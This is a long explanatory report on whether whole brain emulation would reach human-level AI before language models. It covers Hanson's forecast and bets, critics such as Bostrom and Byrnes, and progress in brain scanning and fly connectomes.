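# Brain emulation as the first route to human-level AI: how its defenders answered the rise of language models

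## What was forecast and who forecast it

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed way of making a mind in software by copying an existing one. Technicians would scan a particular human brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave as the scanned person would. Nobody has yet done this for a human. Researchers discuss it as a goal for neuroscience and as one of several routes to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

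Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, predicted that brain emulation would produce human-level AI before programmers could write or train it without copying a brain. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the economy that would follow. Language models, which learn from text and require no brain scan, have advanced faster than any other AI since then. Hanson and others who take emulation seriously have responded to this in several ways. Whether a response works depends on what its author had forecast, and people have wrongly credited several writers with predicting that emulation would come first.

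### The three technologies

The first technical roadmap for emulation, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It begins by distinguishing emulation from simulation: a simulation reproduces a system's outward behavior, and an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) that changes with its inputs I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its rule of change is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. A model of a real brain would probably fail even the test for simulation,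 because the brain's dynamics are likely chaotic and tiny starting errors grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

Hanson calls a working emulation of a human brain an "em". In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked him about the book, and Hanson named three technologies that ems require: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. He said that none was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be within roughly a century.

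In the usual proposal, scanning destroys the brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom describes freezing or vitrifying the brain, cutting it into thin slices, passing the slices under an array of microscopes, and using image-recognition software to trace the connections. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the consensus at the 2007 workshop was that scans would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can achieve that resolution, but their images reveal little about the tissue's chemistry.

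To emulate a brain, a modeller needs the rules by which its cells act as well as a map of their connections. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book of the same name, Hanson explains that the modeller must know how each type of cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Working out these rules is called functionalization, and it can lag far behind mapping. Biologists published the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*' 302 neurons in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that the detailed electrical behaviour of those neurons was still missing.

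The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, and most workshop participants expected the necessary level to be between four and six. A level-four model tracks the firing of neurons and the state of their synapses, and for a human brain it needs about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Level five adds ion channels and membrane voltages, which raises the estimate to 10²². Level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells, which raises it to 10²⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the performance of supercomputers to estimate that a million-dollar machine could run these models by 2019, 2033 and 2044 respectively. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level five is enough. That conclusion relies on the trend in computing power. They thought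 progress in the other two technologies, large-scale scanning and reading cell properties off the images, was much harder to predict because few people worked on either.

### Copying without understanding

Hanson explains the appeal of emulation by comparing it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study what the program does and write a new version, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one. With an emulator, the old program runs unaltered, and the programmer never has to learn how it works. In the brain's case, the cells correspond to the old machine, and whatever makes a person think corresponds to the program. Hanson told Horgan that engineers would need to know how each type of cell handles signals, but not why the whole arrangement produces thought.

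Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that a running model of a brain could be intelligent without the experimenters learning where the intelligence came from. They could build the model from a database of low-level facts about one brain and the local rules for how that brain's state changes from one moment to the next.

The comparison makes emulation look somewhat easier than it is. Someone who emulates an old computer usually has the manual for its processor, but nobody has a manual for the neuron, and functionalization amounts to writing one. Emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which computers have by design and brains may lack. This means there is a level of detail below which differences don't affect larger events, as the exact currents in a chip don't affect the logic it computes. If brains have such a level, a model can stop there. If they have none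 above the level of atoms, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be severely limited or infeasible. They also concede that modellers need some idea of what brain parts do, if only to know which data to collect. Emulation's builders would therefore need to know a great deal of cell biology, even though they wouldn't need a theory of thought.

### Four claims that travel together

Arguments about emulation tend to slide between four claims:

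- Emulation of a human brain is possible.
- It will arrive before any other human-level AI.
- It will matter economically whenever it arrives.
- Research on it is worth funding.

The emulation-first forecast is only the claim that brain emulation will produce human-level AI before any other approach does. It assumes that emulation is possible, but emulation could be possible and still come later. Someone can also want emulation research funded while expecting another approach to reach human-level AI long before emulation does.

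Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called emulation a hugely ambitious project far outside current capabilities, and allowed that it might not be feasible even in theory. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grades success, from an inventory of parts up to an emulation that is conscious, or that is the same person as the original. The grade that matters for a forecast about AI is social role-fit, at which the emulation can do every task in some normally human job. Hanson sets the philosophical grades aside. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), he lists the usual questions about ems (is it conscious? is it me? when will it come?) and says he will instead ask what sort of society ems would live in. The Econlib reviewer complains that he quietly assumes ems are as human as anyone else. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether emulations would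 arrive before other human-level AI.

Hanson's plainest statement that emulation will come first is in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post defending the book. He writes that even if ems take many centuries, they will still arrive before human-level AI built by the usual methods, which he describes as hand-coded algorithms including statistics. His reason is that the usual methods would need centuries at past rates of progress. A long wait for emulation therefore would not refute his forecast, but the earlier arrival of another kind of human-level AI would.

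Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, also expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems appeared. The blog post gives an example. If the usual methods needed three centuries, the world economy, doubling every fifteen years, would double twenty times in that period. If ems arrived at the midpoint, ten doublings would remain. An em economy might double every month, so these would take about ten months. But ems would mostly run much faster than human brains and could fit a century-long career into each doubling. The ten months would feel to them like a thousand years, which is why Hanson thought the period deserved a book.

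Hanson sounded more confident on some occasions than on others. In the blog post, he made the forecast without qualification. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he called emulation "a good guess" for the source of the next great economic transition. He told Horgan that the scenario might not happen, but that it was above the 1% likelihood he thought enough to justify a book. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) quotes a passage from the book in which Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% unconditionally. If the analysis were worthless whenever the assumptions failed, those numbers would imply a probability of about one in three that they hold. This is a loose inference, because both figures are minimums and the assumptions cover more than the order of arrival. Still, it suggests that Hanson thought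 emulation the likeliest single route but was some way from certain of it.

*The Age of Em* describes a world in which ems displace people from most jobs, wages fall to nearly the cost of the hardware an em runs on, and output doubles every few weeks. Hanson told Klein that the book explores what would happen if ems were the first cheap human-level AI. Those results would need a new argument to apply in a world where cheaper software already does most of the work. Sandberg and Bostrom claimed only that copyable brains could have immense economic effects, and that even an improbable event of that size is worth studying.

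Whether to fund the research is a separate question. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?* reports the tentative best guess of a 2011 workshop that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because doing so would probably bring superintelligent machines sooner. Eth (2017) took the opposite view. He argued that it would be safer to get emulation before AI built from scratch, and that research on nanoscale probes for reading neurons could help bring that about. His preference for emulation arriving first is easy to misread as a prediction that it would.

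### Who ranked emulation first

Bostrom is the writer most likely to be wrongly counted among those who forecast that emulation would come first. He co-wrote the roadmap, which says that emulation has a well-defined goal whereas AI offers no clear measure of how far off success is. But the roadmap also lists AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and it ranks neither ahead of the other. A year later, in the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) judged that approaches that imitate the brain were more certain to succeed eventually, but added that some less natural or hybrid method "might well get there sooner".

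His 2014 book of the same title is more definite. In it he gives emulation some chance of being the quickest route to superintelligence, but thinks it fairly likely that AI will get there first even if emulation research goes well. He argues that long before anyone could copy a whole brain, partial results would teach engineers enough to build brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular one. In an article for The Conversation that September, he wrote that we don't know which path will get there first, and repeated the point about partial results.

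Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, belongs with the builders and promoters. *The future cometh* (2011) describes him as a co-founder of Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to emulation, and as a member of the 2007 Oxford group. Carboncopies lists both him and Hanson among the roadmap's contributors, which may be one reason the others have become associated with Hanson's ranking.

| Who and when | Possible? | Before other human-level AI? | Economic importance | Worth funding? |
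|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, roadmap, 2008 | Plausible; before mid-century if level-five detail is enough | No ranking; AI might overtake it | Could be immense | Yes, starting with small brains |
| Bostrom, essay, 2009 | Yes, eventually | Another approach may well be sooner | Not discussed separately | Not discussed |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Strong case that it eventually succeeds | Fairly likely not | Mature AI would make it mostly obsolete | Doubtful; may produce brain-inspired AI instead |
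| Koene, from 2007 | Yes | No stated ranking | No stated position | Yes |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em*, 2016 | Yes, within about a century | **Yes** | Transformative, if ems come first | Not the book's question |
| Eth, 2017 | Yes, probably only with nanoscale probes | Hopes so; no forecast | Not his subject | Yes, for the probes |

Hanson is the only person in the table who made the forecast. His view also appears to have been unusual among AI researchers. In a survey, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence included emulation, while none of the respondents drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did. Those who chose emulation didn't necessarily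 expect it to come first, but since nobody in the most-cited group chose it, it seems unlikely that many leading AI researchers expected that.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that it better predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Further training rewards responses that people or automatic checks mark as good. An emulation would get its abilities, memories and habits from the structure of one person's brain. A language model gets its abilities from training on many people's writing, and no part of it corresponds to any individual's neurons. From here on, this report uses "designed AI" for any AI not copied from an individual brain, including language models. The term is slightly imprecise, because developers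 choose the training procedure but don't set the numbers themselves. They can produce a capable system without knowing in detail how it works. Hanson's comparison with old software had seemed to suggest that only copying offered this advantage.

Three of the answers to the rise of language models support the forecast that emulation will come first: that copying a mind is still easier than designing one, that language models are another AI boom like earlier ones, and that they are less general than an emulated person would be. Two others don't depend on it: that emulations will matter economically even if other AI comes first, and that emulation is worth pursuing as a hedge in case designed AI stalls and as a safeguard in case it goes badly.

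## The argument that copying a mind is easier than designing one

Hanson's main reason for expecting ems first is a general claim about how people replace complicated things. He set it out in a blog post announcing a bet with Joshua Fox over which kind of AI would come to dominate. Some systems, Hanson wrote, hold a great deal of detail that has adapted over time to their surroundings and to other complex systems. Building a substitute for such a system from scratch is hugely expensive, so people gain by adapting the old one, or by making a new framework and moving most of the old detail into it. Applied to minds, the argument goes like this:

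1. The human mind is one of the most complex and finely adapted systems known.
2. The world economy has adapted in great detail to the way human minds work.
3. Rebuilding a system of this kind costs far more than carrying its detail over.
4. Emulation carries over most of the mind's detail, while any other AI would have to reinvent it.
5. AI made from emulations will therefore have a strong competitive advantage, and will dominate first.

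Hanson asserts the first three premises directly. He assumes the fourth without argument by considering only two options, copying all of the mind's detail or reinventing all of it.

He gives bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes as examples of systems that it makes little sense to redesign. Cases that fit are easy to find. Biologists who want a bacterium to make insulin put a gene into a living cell and leave the rest alone. Esperanto, which Ludwik Zamenhof designed in the 1880s to be easier than any natural language, has never displaced one. To get a modern civil code, Turkey's parliament adopted Switzerland's almost whole in 1926.

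Engineers, however, replaced the horse without copying any of its anatomy, even though farms, roads and armies had adapted to it for thousands of years, because a tractor only had to pull. How much detail a replacement must copy depends on how much buyers will pay for, and premise 2 suggests that they will pay for a lot of the detail in a mind. The Econlib reviewer doubted this, expecting ems and other general AI to differ only modestly in practice because people would choose unusually robot-like humans to copy. If that's right, employers would be paying for rather little of what makes a mind human, and what an em inherits from its human original would be worth less than Hanson supposed.

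Premise 3 also doesn't establish the claim about timing. An em may be cheap to produce once the scanners, computers and cell models exist, but developing those tools is a separate cost, and ems have no competitive advantage until that is done. For ems to come first, designed AI must still be short of human level when the tools are ready. *AGI Timelines*, a 2016 blog post, called the slow arrival of other AI one of the book's most important assumptions. Hanson supported this assumption mainly with his estimate that the usual methods would need centuries at past rates of progress.

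### Brain code and written code

Hanson also had a reason to expect slow progress on designed AI, whatever the past rates were. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he compared the "code" in people's heads with the software they write. A brain has identifiable parts, but they are densely connected, so it is less modular than a program, whose parts programmers can usually change one at a time. Brains also cope with local damage much better than programs do. Programmers gain a lot from separating hardware from software, memory from processing, and learning from doing, separations that evolution apparently never found a way to make.

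Written software suffers from what Hanson calls rot. As programmers adapt a program to changing conditions, it becomes more fragile and harder to change usefully.

Hanson treated modularity as a shortcut that lets people build smaller systems quickly, though those systems later rot. Evolution, by contrast, had time to produce one highly integrated system. He concluded that artificial software would lag behind brains for a long time at what brains do best, because closing the gap would need unrealistically large investments. This also helps explain why he expected people to copy brains whole. If a person's common sense depends on dense connections across the brain, an engineer can't extract it as a separate module.

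### What half an emulation would teach

The most common objection is that partial knowledge of the brain would let someone build another kind of AI before anyone could finish a faithful copy. Bostrom argued this in 2014, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has since developed the argument in more detail. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that people trying to emulate a brain would necessarily understand its learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AI. Someone would then presumably build it before the emulation was ready.

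In *The Age of Em*, Hanson defends the idea that a mind can be copied without being understood. He argues that processing signals is the brain's main function, so evolution would have favoured making that processing robust. We should therefore expect the physical quantities that carry signals to be fairly well isolated from everything else going on in a cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work, which suggests that this is true where signals enter the brain. Brain cells are small and have limited complexity, so within a millennium at most, people should understand how each kind handles signals. Since the brain's signal processing is just the sum of what its cells do, anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the whole brain.

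Byrnes quotes this passage in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) and then collects cases in which the isolation seems to fail. One concerns the neurons that release oxytocin when a mother nurses. Every few minutes they fire together and send a pulse of the hormone into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Neuroscientists knew exactly what they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach, but they still took decades to build a model that produced the pulses from the properties of the individual neurons. In the 2008 model that succeeded, chemicals leak out of the dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as only receiving signals. Someone who wanted only to describe what the cells do could have written "short pulse every few minutes during suckling" without knowing any of this.

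Another case is learned disgust. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food afterwards, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Researchers traced this to neurons in which a new taste starts two chemical processes that wind down about three and eight hours later. A laboratory that characterised those neurons by their inputs from the last few seconds would get data that made no sense. Byrnes also cites the few dozen neurons that drive a lobster's stomach rhythms, whose behaviour still isn't fully explained even though their wiring has been known for decades.

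Hanson hoped that the brain was built from a small number of cell types arranged in many ways, which would make the cells easier to understand than the circuits. Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many cell types as functional parts. There are many odd kinds of neuron and synapse to characterise, but he argues that the brain can't have more than hundreds or perhaps the low thousands of functional parts, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. If he's right, studying each type of cell saves no work compared with finding out what each part does.

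These examples show that modellers find their mistakes by comparing a model with behaviour they already understand. Without that check, Byrnes says, they can't tell which missing ingredient made a simulation fail. The check may slow emulation down, and it also produces knowledge that is useful to people building other kinds of AI. Copying without understanding may still be possible. Scientists did eventually model the oxytocin neurons, and Hanson's millennium leaves plenty of time to model the others.

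Koene, who wants emulation to succeed, has come to a similar view. In a podcast interview that Byrnes cites, he said he used to stress that emulation requires understanding only the brain's underlying mechanisms, not everything about it. He now thinks this was a bit naive. It assumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted it correctly into the model's parameters and chosen the right model, all of which needs testing. To test a model of a hippocampus, a region important for memory, researchers have to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works. Koene still holds that they would need to understand only human brains in general, because the scan would supply the details specific to one person's brain.

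Byrnes added the claim that brain-inspired AI would come first, which Koene did not mention in that answer. This claim needs the further assumption that knowing enough to check a copy means knowing enough to design something new. The assumption seems plausible for learning algorithms, because a good test would probably involve working out what the algorithm is. It's less obvious for a brain region that researchers could test against a list of recorded responses.

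AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* makes the same objection with an analogy. Someone in 1900 might have wondered whether the first flying machines would flap like birds. Studying how birds stay up would have helped engineers build a fixed-wing aeroplane, a much simpler machine. They could even have adapted a mostly working mechanical bird into an aeroplane. On this view, partial progress on brain emulation would lead researchers to build another form of AGI first.

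The analogy is persuasive if intelligence resembles flight, where a few principles explain why a wing lifts and feathers aren't necessary. Byrnes thinks it does, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't yet discovered, with the human brain as proof that it exists. Hanson, by contrast, said in a 2019 interview, summarised in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He compared intelligence to organisms and industrial economies, which improve through many small things, and contrasted these with academic fields, where people like to reduce their subjects to simple essences.

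Hanson and Byrnes may be talking about different parts of the mind. An adult's knowledge and habits could be as sprawling as Hanson says even if the procedure that acquired them were compact, as Byrnes's point about genes suggests. In that case, engineers could build a system that learns the detail in its own way, instead of designing it by hand or copying it from a brain.

Byrnes's preferred route to emulation follows this division. He imagines readable code for the brain's learning algorithms, filled with huge unreadable tables of numbers from one person's scan. He thinks emulation's lead would then be very short, since anyone with the readable code could train a new mind without the scan. If emulations did somehow arrive first, he expects other brain-like AI to catch up within a couple of years at most. A lead that short weakens *The Age of Em* less than it seems to, because an economy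 doubling every month would double twenty-four times in two years. But it would leave little time to gain from being first unless the ems were already cheap and numerous.

### Inheriting detail from text

Language models tested premise 4. Their developers wrote only a fairly short learning program, and nearly all the detail in the models came from text that people had written for one another. No programmer had to work out English grammar, contract law or how a joke works, because the models learned these from the text during training.

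A commenter on Byrnes's *8 examples* post describes a similar process as distillation, which in machine learning means training a network on another system's outputs. Those outputs carry indirect traces of the system that produced them, so a network that learns from enough of them can recover part of that system's structure. The commenter argues that a network trained on pictures with human captions is partly distilling the visual systems of the people who wrote the captions. By the same reasoning, a network trained on human writing partly distils the minds of the writers, but it learns from all of them at once and so doesn't become a copy of any one person.

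This is good evidence for premise 3. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, tried to build a mind's knowledge from scratch by having people enter common sense by hand as logical statements. After decades of work, it had nothing like a language model's range. Language models succeeded by taking over an existing body of human detail wholesale. In the Fox post, Hanson named "new frameworks to allow the transfer of most detail" as one of the easy options. He was thinking of ems, but the phrase also describes training on human text rather well.

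The same evidence counts against premise 4, which the conclusion depends on. If designed AI can inherit human detail too, emulation is no longer the only route that avoids the work of reinventing it. So language models support the principle behind Hanson's forecast but remove his reason for thinking that emulation would gain most from it. They don't by themselves refute the forecast that emulation will arrive first.

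Hanson could answer that text carries over too little of a mind. Nobody has written down everything a good nurse notices on entering a room, but a scan of the nurse's brain might capture it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a forum memo on whether emulation could make AI safer, estimates the useful wiring information in one human brain at a few petabytes, or a few million gigabytes, so there is plenty to capture. This answer would save the forecast only if the missing detail mattered for most work and were easier to copy from a brain than to obtain some other way. Developers already let models attempt tasks and reward success, which can teach skills that no text describes, as practice does for people. Hanson's argument about the difficulty of redesign gives no reason to expect scanning to work better than this kind of training.

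The contrast between brain code and written code doesn't settle the matter in his favour either, because a language model resembles both. A trained network is densely connected, like a brain, and uses the same numbers for memory and processing. But developers can move it to new hardware, and they train it before they use it, whereas the brain, according to the 2026 memo, doesn't separate training from use. It is harder to say whether language models rot. A network trained further on new material can lose some of its older skills, which looks like rot. But its developers can keep the original, or train a replacement on much the same text, so they don't have to keep patching one system for decades.

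People have since made the investments that once seemed unrealistically large. According to the memo, hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI, while spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions a year. Hanson's argument about relative difficulty concerns what would happen if the two routes drew similar effort, which they haven't.

A detailed copy of a brain is also expensive to run, because it has to reproduce the brain's machinery as well as its thinking. That machinery includes about 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI processor of a few years ago, mainly because the chips have to hold the state of all those synapses in memory. The memo's summary concludes that emulations are "unlikely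 to ever be competitive" with purpose-built AI for mental work. "Ever" is a strong word, since the outcome depends on future hardware and on how much of a brain a model can leave out. But cheaper hardware helps designed AI as well, so falling prices don't obviously give emulations the advantage that Hanson expected.

### Are language models a kind of em?

Hanson has come close to describing this third way of inheriting human detail. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that future AIs will be humanity's descendants, and that it's a mistake to fear them like invading aliens. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of people shape their behaviour and that of their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He says people are now passing these genes on to AIs because they want AIs that can share their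 world. His examples include laughter, friendship, law and markets.

The essay is about whether to restrain AI. It doesn't mention ems or say how complete the inheritance is, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 4. If most of what shapes human behaviour is in culture, and AI can take it from there, then a brain scan is only one way to pass it on.

Hanson has not gone so far as to call language models ems. Answering a question from the publication Return in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he described brain emulations as "far more human-like" than AI based on language models, and said a world of ems would contain much more of what most people would count as human value. Both views can be right, since a language model might inherit a good deal of humanity and an em nearly all of it. But the difference supports his forecast only if it makes ems better at their jobs or cheaper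 to develop, and a company that wants its accounts checked may not pay extra for a more human-like accountant.

Others have been more willing to make the comparison. Hanson expected ems to come from brain scans. In a short forum post, *Welcome to the decade of Em*, Ozyrus (2023) pointed out that Hanson hadn't anticipated transformers or programs such as AutoGPT. Transformers are the network design behind current language models, and programs like AutoGPT run a model in a loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps.

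The comparison is partly right, because language-model agents share the features of ems that come from being software. A company can copy a trained worker at almost no cost, run the copies side by side and shut them down when the work is finished. It pays for hardware and electricity instead of a salary. But language-model agents lack the features that come from being a particular person. An em would start with a past career, old friendships and a settled character, and much of *The Age of Em* is about what happens when workers like that can be copied. Parts of Hanson's economics may still be useful for thinking about language models, but the likeness doesn't make his forecast true, because he predicted that people would get human-level AI by copying brains.

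### Two bets on the order of arrival

Hanson's bet with Fox is at even odds. The loser pays the value, on the due date, of $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 when they made the bet. The bet comes due when artificial intelligence of human level or above first controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. The control must be fairly direct and routine. Hanson and Fox measure computing power in gate operations, the elementary steps of a digital circuit, and note that human brains have an equivalent. Hanson wins if emulation-based AI then controls more of the AIs' share than other AI does. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense, for example because nobody can tell whether an AI is general.

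The bet originally depended on whether the dominant AI was "closely based on or derived from emulations of human brains". Hanson and Fox soon clarified that they would place the outcome on a spectrum from an emulation of the specific cell connections in one person's brain to the general algorithms typical of AI journals at the time. The end closer to the outcome would decide the winner.

If language-model systems became the dominant AI, Fox would win the bet, because they would be much closer to the journals' end of the spectrum. They learn by a general algorithm, and nothing in them reproduces the connections in anybody's brain. Their training on human writing doesn't help Hanson, because the human end of the spectrum is one person's wiring, not human culture. Even a model trained to imitate one person's letters and diaries would be nearer Fox's end. An emulation of the kind Byrnes imagines,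 with general learning algorithms and one person's scanned memories, would be harder to classify. It would probably count for Hanson, since so much of it came from a particular brain, but the two bettors could reasonably argue about it.

The bet might not be settled until long after language models reached human level, though. The 2026 memo projects about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, which by its central estimate could run some 2,000 emulations at once. The world has about eight billion people. If a brain has roughly as much computing power as it takes to emulate one, the hardware would have to grow about four-million-fold, or double twenty-two times, before AIs could control more computing power than all human brains combined. This estimate is very crude. An emulation probably uses many more operations than are needed to match the brain's useful work, and a lower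 figure for the brain would bring the date much closer.

But the gap matters, because designed AI could take over nearly all mental work years before the bet came due. If ems then appeared and took the larger share of the hardware, Hanson would win his bet with Fox even though the emulation-first forecast had failed. The bet depends on which kind of AI is ahead when AI as a whole overtakes humanity in computing power, so it fits his argument from competitive advantage better than a forecast about which comes first.

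Hanson has a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, a question for users of the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett described the bet as being on "whether ems will come before de novo AGI", meaning whether brain emulations will come before artificial general intelligence built from scratch. On the ordinary meaning of those words, Hanson would lose if a language-model system counted as AGI before ems arrived, even if ems succeeded later.

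The bet uses "de novo" to distinguish other AI from ems, so a language model would count as de novo even though it inherits from the writings of millions of people. Any serious dispute would be over whether the system was general enough to qualify. In October 2024, the Metaculus community, with 71 people forecasting, gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

If 3% is about right, even odds on which arrives first would be terrible for Hanson. The figure doesn't apply directly to the Fox bet, which gives ems extra time, and forecasters who may wait decades for an answer have had little chance to learn how accurate they are on questions like this one. Even odds suggest that Hanson thought ems were at least as likely as not to win, but they don't show exactly what he believed. He said the main benefit of more people betting would be to discover the odds at which the two sides were willing to trade,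 and he asked who else would take a side, and at what odds.

### "A bit more likely"

Hanson's own published comparison of emulation with language models is much milder than the 2016 forecast. In his answer in Return, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150, and he ended by guessing that emulation-based AI was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first.

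Hanson's answer is undated, but he probably wrote it in 2021 or 2022. It mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demonstrations making the news, and OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021. It doesn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which soon became the most common example. The author note still lists a position at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. Language models in 2021 and 2022 could produce fluent text but were much less capable than they became over the next four years, so we can't infer from the answer what odds he would give in December 2026.

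Even so, Hanson's answer already retreated somewhat from the unqualified forecast in his 2016 blog post. "A bit more likely" puts emulation only slightly ahead of one particular rival, and if other routes also had a chance, its overall probability of being first could have been below one half. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the argument from inherited detail. If language models had to reinvent everything that an emulation inherits, they should have been much less likely than emulation to come first. Hanson may have come to think that language models inherit a good deal too, or he may have become less hopeful about scanning brains, but he doesn't give a reason in the answer.

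According to AISafety.info, he still believed in 2024 that ems would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. The report is secondhand and gives no probability, though the word "cheap" matches how he described the book's scenario to Klein. On that wording, a language-model system that could do everything people do would not yet prove him wrong if it cost more to run than people cost to hire.

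## How far brain emulation has come

Emulation could still arrive first if it were advancing quickly enough. Nobody has yet faithfully copied even a roundworm's nervous system, but the field has progressed. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) compare it with Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and find substantial advances in recording, mapping and simulating brains, although they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

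To copy a brain, a team would have to preserve it, scan it, reconstruct its wiring from the images, turn the wiring diagram into a working model, run the model and validate it against the original. Mapping the wiring has become far faster and cheaper, but researchers have hardly started to work out the rules by which a brain changes as it learns.

### Preserving and scanning

Preservation is probably the easiest step. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, and can then take as long as they need to slice and photograph it. But they can't record brain activity after fixing, so any activity data from the same individual has to be collected first. Laboratories have fixed and scanned whole fly and larval zebrafish brains. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain they have mapped finely enough to see synapses are about a cubic millimetre.

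The main obstacle to scanning a human brain is its size. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* works up from the mouse. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The best electron microscopes capture up to 200 million voxels per second, so one microscope would need about 80 years and 20 would need four. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger:

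80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

A laboratory would need 19,000 electron microscopes running continuously to finish in ten years. The cost would be on the order of $100 billion, according to the memo.

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution, though the memo describes the scan as if it had already been done. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, projected that the scan would take 20 microscopes about five years. That rate would raise the total for a human brain to 240,000 microscope-years. The memo's author wrote it with an AI model's help and says the model produced most of the appendices, which contain much of the detailed costing. The scanning arithmetic is sound, but the cost estimates are rough.

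Light microscopes may eventually be much faster than electron microscopes. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original size, so synapses are visible under ordinary light. They can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. So far the method is slower than electron microscopy. The most advanced version imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, one microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to image a human brain.

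Other light microscopes capture voxels 56 times as fast, but not yet at a high enough resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with the better tissue preparation, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of perhaps $4 billion. To finish within a year, a project would need 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. These numbers assume a single round of staining. If a model requires data on more proteins than one round can show, the time and cost go up in proportion.

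### Reconstructing the wiring

Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. This step has improved a lot. The first roundworm connectome took 15 years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost around $100 per neuron.

In 2018, people needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct one fruit fly neuron. The FlyWire project, which published a female fly's brain in 2024, reduced this to 19 minutes of correction per neuron. Its map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and took 33 person-years of correction.

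Berg, Beckett, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, then mapped 166,691 neurons across a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Because the neck was intact, biologists can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs in a single animal. The reconstruction took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and the map appeared in *Cell* in 2026. Another team's map of a fly's entire nervous system came out in *Nature* in June 2026, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reported.

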